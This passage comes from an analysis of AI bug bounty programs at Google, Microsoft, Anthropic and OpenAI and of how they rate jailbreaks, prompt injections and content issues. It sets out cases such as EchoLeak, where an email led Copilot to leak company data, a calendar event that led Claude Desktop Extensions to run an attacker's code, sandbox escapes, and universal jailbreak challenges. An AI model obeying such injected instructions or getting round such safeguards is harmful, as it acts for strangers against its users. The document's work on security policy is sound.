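One reason was that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. This is a fair point about a user who gets a chatbot to swear, since nobody else sees the result, but it is weaker when the output reaches other people, as the bank messages do. Google already assesses uncertain harm in its abuse program, where staff estimate what a spammer might do with an unlimited contact lookup. The real obstacle may be whom Google counts as a victim. Its impact rating refers to harm to users and the size of the user base, and the people who receive a scam message may not use the product that wrote it.

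Google's most practical objection was that it had trouble reconciling jailbreaks with its "first reporter wins" rule. Two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same flaw. If Google pays for each wording, one person can paraphrase a single trick fifty times and claim fifty rewards, but if it treats all role-playing as one flaw, it may refuse to pay for something new. Prompt injections raise the same problem, yet Google accepts them when they harm a victim. Its abuse rules also let the reward panel give a single reward for several closely related reports. Google could group jailbreaks by their remedy, counting two wordings as duplicates if the same change to a classifier stops both, but then it wouldn't know how many people to pay until after the repair.

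Google's remaining argument was that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and that fully mitigating them may be impossible. The value of a bounty report depends partly on how many similar flaws remain. Fixing one flaw makes an attacker's work harder if only ten exist, but changes almost nothing if there are a million. The argument fails if jailbreaks come in families that a developer can block entirely, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave contend. It is also hard to reconcile with Google's abuse program, through which the company pays for reports about spam techniques without expecting to end spam.

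*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that other developers have offered rewards only for novel universal jailbreaks. This rule excludes the many jailbreaks that are one-off tricks. Google instead planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other problems excluded from its reward program, partly to work out how to rate their impact and recognize duplicates. A grant can pay for a period of research, so Google does not have to determine who found each jailbreak first.

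### Why rare failures are hard to confirm

Google also had trouble reproducing the behavior described in reports, including those it accepted. It found that even a well-written report with a clear screen recording sometimes wasn't enough. When a test fails, its staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the reporter did, or the behavior appears only about once in a hundred attempts.

Twenty failed attempts to reproduce a reported behavior are only weak evidence that the report is mistaken. If the behavior appears in 1% of runs and each run is independent, the chance of missing it 20 times in a row is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Suppose an employee starts out thinking that the report is equally likely to be mistaken or to describe a real behavior with that 1% rate. The employee should still put the chance that it is real at about 45% after 20 failures, and at about 27% after 100.

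OpenAI's 50% rule spares it most of this work for agent hijacks. Google set no percentage in its 2023 criteria, though it required some attacks to work "reliably". Without a set percentage, Google can accept reports of rare but very harmful failures, but researchers face more uncertainty and Google has more testing to do.

More attempts to reproduce a problem don't help if the employee is testing the wrong model. Google noted that closely related models can respond differently, and that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) varies between products and over time. A problem can therefore disappear and return. Google said it would look for ways to collect the technical details needed to reproduce problems while protecting users' privacy.

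### The AI Vulnerability Reward Program

On October 6, 2025, Google moved AI issues from its abuse program to a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that two Google security engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". The new program covers issues in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral to the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A faulty login page on an AI product would presumably still go to the general security program.

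Google divides the qualifying issues into eight categories, two labeled S and six labeled A, evidently for security and abuse. It pays most for problems in its flagship products, which include the AI features of Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail. AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and non-core Workspace applications are in a standard tier, and most other AI integrations are in a third tier. The amounts below come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

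| Category | What an attacker does | Top base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 (flagship), $15,000 (standard) |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Extracts sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 (flagship and standard), $10,000 (other) |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code on a Google-branded site that other users see, with no warning that it is user content | $5,000 |
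| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Persistently alters a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Reaches data that access controls should protect | Less than $5,000 |
| Unauthorized use | Turns on server features without permission | Less than $5,000 |
| Denial of service | Persistently stops a product from working for a victim | Less than $5,000 |

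Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a $20,000 reward to $30,000. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google uses the same multipliers as in its other programs. Under its general security rules of February 2025, Google multiplied the reward by 1.5 for an exceptional report, which had to include a root-cause analysis and a proposed patch or effective mitigation. Outsiders can often provide these for ordinary software, but doing so is much harder for a language model because even the developer may not know why a particular hidden instruction works.

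Google put security and abuse issues into one reward table. A single panel now assesses them and, in Google's words, issues "the highest reward possible across the abuse and security tables", as SecurityWeek reported. The leaked mail is data exfiltration, which has a maximum reward of $15,000 in a flagship product. It might also count as a rogue action because the assistant sent mail from the victim's account, and this could raise the maximum by $5,000. The researcher doesn't have to choose the right label to get the higher amount. OpenAI puts the same leak in its safety program, where the reported maximum is $7,500.

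Google still values the two traditions differently. It pays at most $5,000 in any of the six abuse categories, down from a maximum of $13,337 when the abuse program covered AI. An AI problem that Google would once have rated high in both probability and impact may now earn less, unless it changes a victim's account or exposes sensitive data.

Press accounts differ on whether Google's rewards cover prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine listed it among the exclusions, while TechRadar listed it among the vulnerabilities covered. The reward categories may explain the difference, because Google pays for the result of an attack. An injection that changes a victim's account qualifies, but one that only makes a chatbot write something offensive does not. This is close to the outcome-based view that Piao and colleagues describe.

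### Sending content issues to the feedback button

Google asks researchers to report jailbreaks, hallucinations and alignment issues (cases where a model does not behave as its developers intended) through the feedback function inside each product. According to SecurityWeek, Google does not consider a reward program "the right format" for these issues because the program's main purpose is to encourage and promptly reward reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse.

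Kotsovinos and Flynn gave a more specific reason. The feedback function captures details, such as the user's context and the model's version, that Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behavior. Those teams can then carry out long-term safety training across the whole model.

This is a sensible answer to the problem Google described in 2024. An employee who knows which version gave the wrong dose and what the user typed beforehand can test the right model under similar conditions. People who have never heard of a bug bounty are the most likely to notice a wrong dose, and they can easily find the button.

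It explains Google's choice of channel better than it explains the lack of payment. Google could attach the same details to a report and still pay for the few that expose a serious failure. Kotsovinos and Flynn also do not mention a reply, public credit or any way to follow a feedback report. A researcher who has spent weeks on a technique that defeats a model's safeguards would use the same channel as a user who dislikes the tone of an answer.

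The arrangement resembles the one Brown and Henson described in 2018, when Google rewarded reports of ways to defeat its spam defenses and sent reports of individual spam emails elsewhere. A single wrong dose is like an individual spam email, since it is one bad output. A jailbreak that works repeatedly is closer to the techniques Google rewarded, because it is a method for getting past a defense, but Google treats it as a content issue.

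### Payouts and the changes of 2026

Kotsovinos and Flynn put Google's total AI rewards at more than $430,000 by October 2025. Most of that money appears to have come from a live AI hacking event that Google held for invited researchers in Tokyo in April 2025. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the event produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. Added to the $50,000 from the first year, that is slightly more than the reported total, so Google may have paid some of the Tokyo rewards later. Rewards averaged roughly $5,700 per report at the event, compared with about $360 in the first year. The invited specialists may have found more serious problems, but the totals are little help in estimating what an ordinary researcher can expect to earn.

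The new program had paid $350,000 by the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*, while heise's *Google* gives $390,000. Both put total AI rewards at $890,000, about 5% of the $17.1 million Google paid across all its programs that year. SecurityWeek reported another $482,000 for abuse issues unrelated to AI.

In 2026, Google changed several of its other programs because researchers were using AI to find and write up bugs. In May it revised the Android and Chrome programs to favor flaws that automated tools struggle to find (Help Net Security, *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*, 2026). By early October it had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, attributed the pause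 to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Google had warned in March about reports of low-impact issues and of bugs that AI had made up.

These changes do not apply to the AI program, but they are relevant to the argument about jailbreaks. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and that the average report is three times as long. If duplicates of ordinary bugs already take up that much of Google's time, rewarding every jailbreak could attract far more, since a language model can rewrite a working prompt indefinitely. This makes Google's concern about duplicates stronger than it was in 2024, but the concern is still about volume, which a company could also limit by accepting only universal jailbreaks or only reports from invited researchers.

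### "We buy bugs, not silence"

Google summarizes its position on publication as "we buy bugs, not silence". In its 2024 review, Google said it does not try to control which issues researchers disclose or how, and that it regularly comments on drafts researchers share before publishing. It applies the same policy to generative AI bugs as to other bugs.

The policy rewards researchers only if they give Google time to fix the problem before they publish, so Google does pay for silence, but only for a limited time. The general rules are a little softer. Google says that reports published too early will "usually not qualify" and that it considers each case separately. OpenAI's 2023 rules were stricter because researchers needed the company's authorization to publish.

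In these rules, Google does not say exactly how long a researcher must wait before publishing. It promises to repair problems in a "sensible timeframe" and asks for "reasonable" notice in return. Both sides can usually tell when a faulty web page has been repaired, but with a prompt injection, Google might block the reported wording in a week and still be working on the underlying weakness a year later. The researcher and Google could then reasonably disagree about whether it was time to publish.

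Under *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports that researchers submit to the Google & Alphabet VRP from December 1, 2026, if they earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after issuing the reward and telling the researcher. Researchers can stay anonymous and suggest edits before publication. Google names only this general program, so it is unclear whether it will also publish AI reports. If it did, the $10,000 threshold would exclude all six abuse categories. Google also exempts special events and grants that may involve unreleased products, which could keep findings from an event like the one in Tokyo unpublished.

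Google offers no reward for reports of content issues, so a researcher who publishes a Gemini jailbreak on the day they find it has no payment to lose, though Google still asks for reasonable notice. Google's terms may also permit testing for jailbreaks. Its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, and Google says these allow journalists, academics and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons. These exceptions are narrower than safe harbor.

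## Microsoft's severity table and reports that developers declined

Microsoft publishes a table of severity ratings for AI vulnerabilities, so researchers can estimate how the company will treat a report before they send it. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles vulnerability reports for the whole company, introduced the ratings in August 2023. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (Microsoft, 2023) presented them as a common framework for outside researchers and Microsoft's engineers to discuss a report's impact.

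Microsoft has since revised the table. The current version, *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, separates security vulnerabilities from "content-related issues" and gives severity ratings only to the vulnerabilities.

### How Microsoft rates AI vulnerabilities

Microsoft divides AI vulnerabilities into two groups. The first, inference manipulation, means changing a model's response to an individual request without changing the model itself. It includes prompt injection and input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input to make the model produce an incorrect output. For example, small changes to a photograph might make a model misidentify its subject.

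Microsoft rates both of them by what the attacker gains and what the victim has to do. The rating is Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to do something first, such as click a link. Microsoft lists no severity for an attack that only lets someone influence or manipulate the model's output.

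This follows from Microsoft's argument in 2023 that being able to insert text into a prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. Inserting an instruction that makes the model perform a completely different task would count as one, but inserting irrelevant information would not. Reports were out of scope if only the attacker saw the altered response.

The second group is inferential information disclosure, in which an attacker works out protected information by questioning a model through its normal interface. If the attacker finds the same information in a badly configured storage account, Microsoft applies its ordinary security ratings. An inference counts only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident that it is correct, though Microsoft does not say how confident. Microsoft then rates severity by how sensitive the information is, using data classes from its severity table for online services.

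| What the attacker infers | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| Other users' inputs | Important | Low | Low |
| The contents of training records | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Sensitive attributes of people or things in training records | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
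| Sensitive properties of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |

Microsoft rates stealing a confidential model as more severe than extracting a user's confidential input. However, it would rate the theft of the same user's data as Critical if the attacker used a prompt injection that required no click. Researchers may also be unable to predict a rating from the table, because an outsider who reconstructs a training record won't necessarily know how Microsoft has classified that record.

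Microsoft has narrowed some of its definitions. In 2023, it listed extracting a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) as a type of vulnerability, but it now says this is not one. It also had a third group, model manipulation, for attacks that tampered with a model or its data during training, but dropped it from its Copilot bounty in September 2025 to match the severity table.

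Microsoft also changed how it rates attacks that alter the responses other users receive. In its 2023 explanation, it said it would give these attacks a higher severity. In the current table, they get a rating only if they also steal data or perform a privileged action.

This leaves the status of some real manipulation unclear. Microsoft has reported that companies hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons that tell a user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. It found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and warned that they could bias advice on health, finance and security without the user knowing. The attack leaks no data, so it seems to fall in the unrated row, unless Microsoft considers writing to the assistant's memory a privileged action. Google would probably reward a report of the attack as context manipulation.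 Microsoft has still deployed defenses against the practice in Copilot, so a missing severity rating does not mean that the company ignores a problem.

### Content issues: accepted but not rated

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, distinguishes security impacts, such as data theft, from safety impacts, which it relates to illegal and harmful content. Microsoft's severity page makes a similar distinction. Microsoft decides whether a content issue is in scope for investigation but does not rank it against others.

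The page describes eleven categories of content:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm;
- false information and election misinformation, as two categories;
- sexual content, hate speech, self-harm and incitement to violence;
- offensive language and unfair treatment of demographic groups;
- malicious uses;
- child sexual exploitation and abuse material, which MSRC cannot accept and which people must report through the product or a separate Microsoft form.

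Microsoft considers how detailed the model's response was, how easily people could find the information elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model. It focuses on finished services rather than experimental or internal ones.

The fraudulent bank messages fit Microsoft's "malicious uses" category quite well. The category covers content that significantly reduces the "effort, expertise, or resources" needed for harmful or unlawful activity, especially if the content is not widely available. A fraudster could write the messages without Copilot, but under Microsoft's definition, saving 50 hours of work can still matter. Google excludes harms "already possible with other tools" and makes no exception for cases where AI reduces the effort needed.

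The wrong dose is harder to classify because Microsoft's category for false information requires an intent to deceive or manipulate the public, and the assistant's mistake involved no such intent. Microsoft could still investigate, since it lists system malfunctions as a cause of content problems and says its categories are not exhaustive. An agent that deleted a user's files by mistake would be even harder to classify, because there would be no attacker and no harmful text.

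Researchers submit content issues through the same MSRC portal as vulnerabilities and select "AI derived harm" as the impact. In 2023, Microsoft sent people with out-of-scope AI findings to each product's feedback channel, as Google still does with content complaints. The portal is a more formal route, but Microsoft does not pay researchers for content issues they submit through it.

Microsoft may eventually be able to rank some of these reports on a shared severity scale for jailbreaks. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed the scale on June 30, 2026, and is drafting it with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score ordinary vulnerabilities from 0 to 10.

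### What the Copilot bounty pays for

Microsoft has a separate bounty for the consumer version of Copilot, its AI assistant. The *Copilot Bounty Program* normally pays $100 to $30,000, according to its rules as revised on October 20, 2026. A report must demonstrate a vulnerability of at least Moderate severity that Microsoft can reproduce on the latest version of the product.

The amount depends on both the severity and the type of flaw:

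| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

These amounts are for complete reports. Microsoft pays a tenth as much for incomplete ones, so the quality of a report affects the payment more than a step in severity does. A complete report of an Important prompt injection earns $4,000, while an incomplete report of a Critical one earns $800.

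A report of the leaked mail would earn $8,000 as a Critical case of inference manipulation. If Microsoft also accepted it as information disclosure, the reward would be $12,000, because Microsoft pays only the highest award a report qualifies for. The $12,000 falls between the $7,500 maximum in OpenAI's safety program and the $15,000 Google pays for data theft from a flagship product.

Microsoft asks researchers to include the conversation ID in their reports, which they can get by typing a command into the chat. The ID should help staff find out what happened in the session. A formal report can therefore supply some of the context that Google gets from its feedback buttons.

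Microsoft does not normally pay rewards for reports of leaked system prompts, hallucinated code execution, content issues or prompt injections that affect only the attacker. It also excludes vulnerabilities that require "extensive or unlikely user actions" or that result from how a user has configured the product. It sends reports about OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so a researcher may first have to work out whether a fault in Copilot comes from the model or from the software around it.

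A less predictable exclusion covers types of vulnerability for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Microsoft can sensibly decline to pay repeatedly for examples of a problem it is already trying to solve, but researchers cannot easily know what its engineers are investigating. Prompt injection is an obvious candidate for this exclusion. Microsoft (2025) described the indirect form as difficult to mitigate and named data theft as one of its most widely demonstrated effects.

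The bounty does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Microsoft ran a separate bounty for that product from February 17 to March 18, 2026, but only for participants in a live hacking event. Researchers may have another way to earn a bounty for flaws in it, because in December 2025 Microsoft brought all its online services into the scope of its bounty program by default (Microsoft, 2025).

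### EchoLeak: a report that Microsoft accepted

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security discovered a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that closely resembles the example of the leaked mail. An outsider could email an employee and make the assistant reveal the company's internal data. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper analyzing the case, the attacker did not need access to Copilot.

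EchoLeak fits the severity table easily. The email changed Copilot's response without changing the model, so it was inference manipulation. The attacker could obtain another user's data, so the prompt injection had a security impact. The employee did not have to click anything, so the current rating would be Critical.

Microsoft did rate the flaw Critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3, according to *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record on the website of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The record describes the flaw as "AI command injection", which is close to the term Microsoft introduced in 2023.

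An attack labeled "zero-click" can still depend on the victim using the product. The *EchoLeak* paper assumes that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally, and the attack depends on Copilot processing the email. Ordinary use of an assistant evidently does not count as user interaction that would lower the rating. This is reasonable, since people buy an email assistant to read their email, but the line between Critical and Important therefore depends partly on what a company regards as normal use.

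The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, gave EchoLeak a lower score of 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft and the NVD agreed that an attacker could reach the flaw over a network and needed neither privileges nor any action by the user. The CVSS formula suggests where they may have differed. If an attack of this kind is easy to carry out and causes a serious loss of confidentiality, it scores:

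- 7.5 if the damage stays within the vulnerable component's own area of authority;
- 8.6 if it reaches resources beyond that area;
- 9.3 if it also causes a minor loss of integrity.

The gap may therefore come largely from a disagreement about whether Copilot crossed a boundary when it retrieved the company's data. Microsoft gave the flaw in its own product the higher severity score, which is some evidence that companies don't always play down their flaws.

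The repair took longer than the rating might suggest. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim waited until the repair was complete before publishing on June 11, about five months after the discovery. Gruss considered that very slow and partly blamed the time it took to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft's 2023 classification already mentioned instructions that enter a model from another source and affect other users, so having a category for the flaw did not guarantee a quick response.

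Microsoft told Goldman that EchoLeak had not affected customers, and SC Media reported that customers did not need to install anything. Aim's researchers blamed EchoLeak on the mixing of instructions and data, the basic fault that David C describes. Microsoft accepted the report even though it could not remove that fault from language models. To fix EchoLeak, it only had to stop data from leaking by this route.

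Microsoft's later ratings do not always match the table. In June 2026, SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* reproduced a news report that Microsoft had rated another data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot as critical, although the victim had to click a link. The table alone would have made it Important. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that a different one-click leak in Copilot received a CVSS score of 8.8, or "high". Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which may explain why similar attacks receive different ratings.

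### The Copilot reports of January 2026

Microsoft declined four reports about Copilot from John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, who made the dispute public in early January 2026. According to *Copilot and Prompt Injection*, a blog post by the security company TecnetOne, Russell said that direct and indirect prompt injection could reveal Copilot's system prompt, and that he could bypass its restrictions on uploaded files and run commands in its isolated Linux environment.

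Microsoft closed the cases because the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities" (quoted by the security blog HackingPassion). According to TecnetOne, Microsoft's reasons were that the findings crossed no defined security boundary, the effects stayed within the user's own session, and Russell had not gained extra privileges or access to anyone's data.

Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused inputs that Copilot accepted. He took this as evidence that Copilot had inadequate controls and that Microsoft could not dismiss the behavior as a limitation of all language models.

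His comparison makes it hard for Microsoft to claim that an input is impossible to block, because a competing product blocks it. EchoLeak also weakens that claim, because Microsoft repaired the flaw even though the underlying confusion between instructions and data remains. But Microsoft's main reason for declining was the lack of a victim, and Claude's refusal doesn't show that Copilot's acceptance harmed anyone.

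The three kinds of finding also deserve different answers. Microsoft has a good case for declining the report about the system prompt. According to TecnetOne, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, considers exposure of a system prompt dangerous only if the prompt contains sensitive data or the developer relies on it to enforce security rules. Microsoft's decision would be harder to defend if Russell had found a password in the prompt, but TecnetOne does not suggest that he did.

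It is less clear whether the way around the file restriction was a vulnerability. CERT/CC's definition includes ways around a security policy, and a ban on certain files looks like a policy. But Microsoft may have banned them for security, or only because Copilot handles them badly. If the ban was for security, Microsoft should have fixed the bypass, even if Russell had not yet shown how it could hurt another user.

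In another report about commands in the isolated environment, Eye Security, a security company, described obtaining administrator access inside the container that serves as Copilot's sandbox. Its researchers wrote that they had gained "absolutely nothing" from this, since they found no useful files and no way out of the container. Microsoft nevertheless rated the flaw a Moderate vulnerability, fixed it and credited them, but paid no reward because only Important and Critical findings qualified.

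Neither finding harmed another user, as far as the published accounts show. Microsoft may have treated them differently because it lets ordinary users run code in Copilot's container but does not intend them to become the container's administrator. If so, Microsoft sometimes accepts reports of a crossed security boundary even when no other user was harmed, and it declined Russell's reports because it did not consider the limits he had passed to be security boundaries.

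Neither TecnetOne nor HackingPassion reports a later fix for Russell's findings. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft patched a different Copilot flaw, called Reprompt, about a week after he went public. With Reprompt, one click could expose a victim's conversation history and recently opened files to an attacker, whereas Russell's reports had identified no victim.

### Claude Desktop Extensions and the threat model

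LayerX, another security company, published a report on February 9, 2026 that did identify a victim. It concerned Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's assistant to programs and data on a person's computer. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, a malicious calendar event could lead Claude to run an attacker's code on the victim's machine. LayerX gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10, the maximum.

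Anthropic declined to fix the zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A threat model describes the attackers and attacks that a developer means to defend against. Anthropic described the feature as a local development tool, which suggests that it expected users to choose their extensions carefully and accept what those extensions could do.

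Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, answered that a calendar event "should never be able to compromise an endpoint", meaning a user's computer, according to The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*. His objection concerns the combination of a low-risk source of information, the calendar, with a high-risk tool, a program that runs commands. A user might be comfortable with each without realizing that the assistant could carry an instruction from one to the other.

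LayerX's findings led to an argument over whether AI companies should ship products with safe settings or leave their customers' security staff to adjust them. Nobody seriously disputed the findings themselves, and CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reported that even Anthropic accepted the facts.

Anthropic's position has some merit. A developer may install an extension because it can run commands, and it would be useless for the job if it couldn't. Any ordinary program with the same access could also do serious damage, and people generally accept that risk when they install one. Microsoft's Copilot rules similarly exclude vulnerabilities that depend on a user's configuration, so Microsoft might also have declined a report like this, even though its severity table rates privileged actions without a click as Critical.

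The user agreed to let Claude use the extensions, but not to let everyone who can send a calendar invitation control them. Under the privilege rule that David C relays, Claude would not be allowed to run commands on the user's computer while reading a stranger's invitation. Anthropic could apply that limit and still let users run commands through Claude, although a request that combines the calendar with other tools would then need more approvals.

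Anthropic's marketing may also matter here. Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, a summary of a news report, says the extensions were promoted as sandboxed and came with permission controls. LayerX argued that the protection fell well short of what people expect from a sandbox. If the summary is accurate, Anthropic gave users some reason to expect a boundary that its threat model did not include.

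The accounts from February 2026 report no fix. LayerX wrote that Anthropic had decided not to fix the problem "at this time", which leaves open a later fix. The case is also in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, where OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026) describes it as a critical vulnerability. That description is an AI-generated summary, not an independent finding that Anthropic was wrong.

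### Who decides where the boundary lies

In these disputes, the researchers and the companies mostly agreed about what the products did but disagreed about whether the company had promised to prevent it. A developer that calls a result "expected behavior" may mean that it designed the product to work that way, or only that it knows about the behavior and cannot reliably stop it.

The first meaning can justify refusing a report if users also understood the design. For example, a person who runs code in a sandbox built for that purpose has not found a flaw. The second meaning is a poor reason to refuse a report, because a known weakness can still hurt people, and EchoLeak shows that a company can often limit the harm without removing the weakness.

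The developer usually decides which boundaries count. Microsoft accepts or rejects bounty submissions at its "sole discretion", and it assigned EchoLeak's CVE number and initial score. The NVD could publish a different score, but only after Microsoft had accepted the report. Microsoft knows more than an outsider about how its permissions should work, but it also has to pay for repairs, which gives it an interest in drawing the boundary narrowly.

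When a developer declines a report, the researcher can publish it, as Russell and LayerX did. Coordinated disclosure offers little reason to wait if the company plans no fix. Publication can help users of an extension, who can remove it or disconnect their calendar, but it also informs attackers. Users of a service that runs on the developer's servers have fewer ways to protect themselves, mainly giving it less data or no longer using it.

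Product documentation can be better evidence of what a developer promised than a threat model that users have never seen. If the developer clearly warns users on the permission screen that calendar text may cause commands to run, it can fairly argue that they accepted the risk. But if the developer tells them only that Claude may read the calendar, Paz's expectation is more reasonable, whatever the developer decided internally.

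## Anthropic and OpenAI: bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for universal jailbreaks. Each gives selected researchers a fixed list of dangerous questions that its model should refuse, and pays if a single technique gets the model to answer them. The company decides before testing begins which safeguard researchers have to defeat and what counts as defeating it, which avoids much of the argument over boundaries.

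The technique has to be a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. A narrow jailbreak depends on the wording or context of a particular question. The prompt that produced the fraudulent bank messages was probably narrow, and neither company would pay for it under these programs.

### Anthropic's program from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic announced its bounty for universal jailbreaks on August 8, 2024. It offered up to $15,000 for techniques that worked in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Invited researchers tested an unreleased safeguard. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

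Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output, though Anthropic already rewarded invited researchers for some safety issues. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that many earlier bounties had specifically excluded jailbreaks, and that people broadly recognized all deployed models were "jailbreakable to some extent". Anthropic accepted only repeatable techniques that produced a variety of bad outputs. It would have rejected, for example, a report of a model revealing credit card information once if nobody could reproduce it.

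The safeguard was a set of classifiers that applied a written list of principles about which content to allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people looking for universal jailbreaks. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, noted that no participant in the private test got answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak.

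The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power. A jailbreak bounty tests whether a safeguard lets harmful requests through, but not whether it blocks harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would pass. Anthropic reported that an updated version was similarly robust and increased refusals by only 0.38%, but it tested robustness with synthetic attacks, not attacks by people.

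In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum bounty to $25,000 for a round that tested unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and covered only CBRN topics. The round ended that month, and on May 22 Anthropic moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), with terms dated March 16, 2026, lists a higher maximum bounty of $35,000. Anthropic now accepts applications and submissions at any time, but it pays only for jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. Participants mainly test the classifiers that protect its most advanced released model, with occasional rounds for classifiers it hopes to launch later. Once accepted, they receive the questions and free access to the model. Anthropic also uses their attacks to check whether its monitoring systems detect them.

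### The public challenge of February 2025

Between the private test and the May round, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from February 3 to 10, 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question on a CBRN topic. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass every level with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with one universal jailbreak.

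According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak, and two used several individual jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than the two advertised prizes combined.

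The public therefore found a universal jailbreak within eight days, while the invited researchers had found none in thousands of hours. The public test had eight questions instead of ten and may have used a different version of the classifiers. Even so, the result suggests caution about any claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, because the strength of that claim depends heavily on how many people have looked and how varied their methods were.

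Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal of the private test. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. The public results partly support him. The two teams that used several jailbreaks got past the safeguards on the same eight questions as the team that used one, so an attacker without a universal jailbreak could still have got those answers with more work.

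Universality is a better measure of how much effort an attack takes. Someone trying to build a weapon would have many questions, including some that no bounty lists, and a universal technique saves them from finding a new jailbreak for each one. That is a good reason to pay more for universal techniques, but not to pay nothing for a narrow one that reveals something very dangerous.

### OpenAI's biological-risk bounties

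OpenAI has run similar bounties since at least July 2025. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reported that OpenAI's public safety program refers researchers to these private campaigns.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. Each attempt had to start in a new chat. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. It said it might make smaller awards for partial success.

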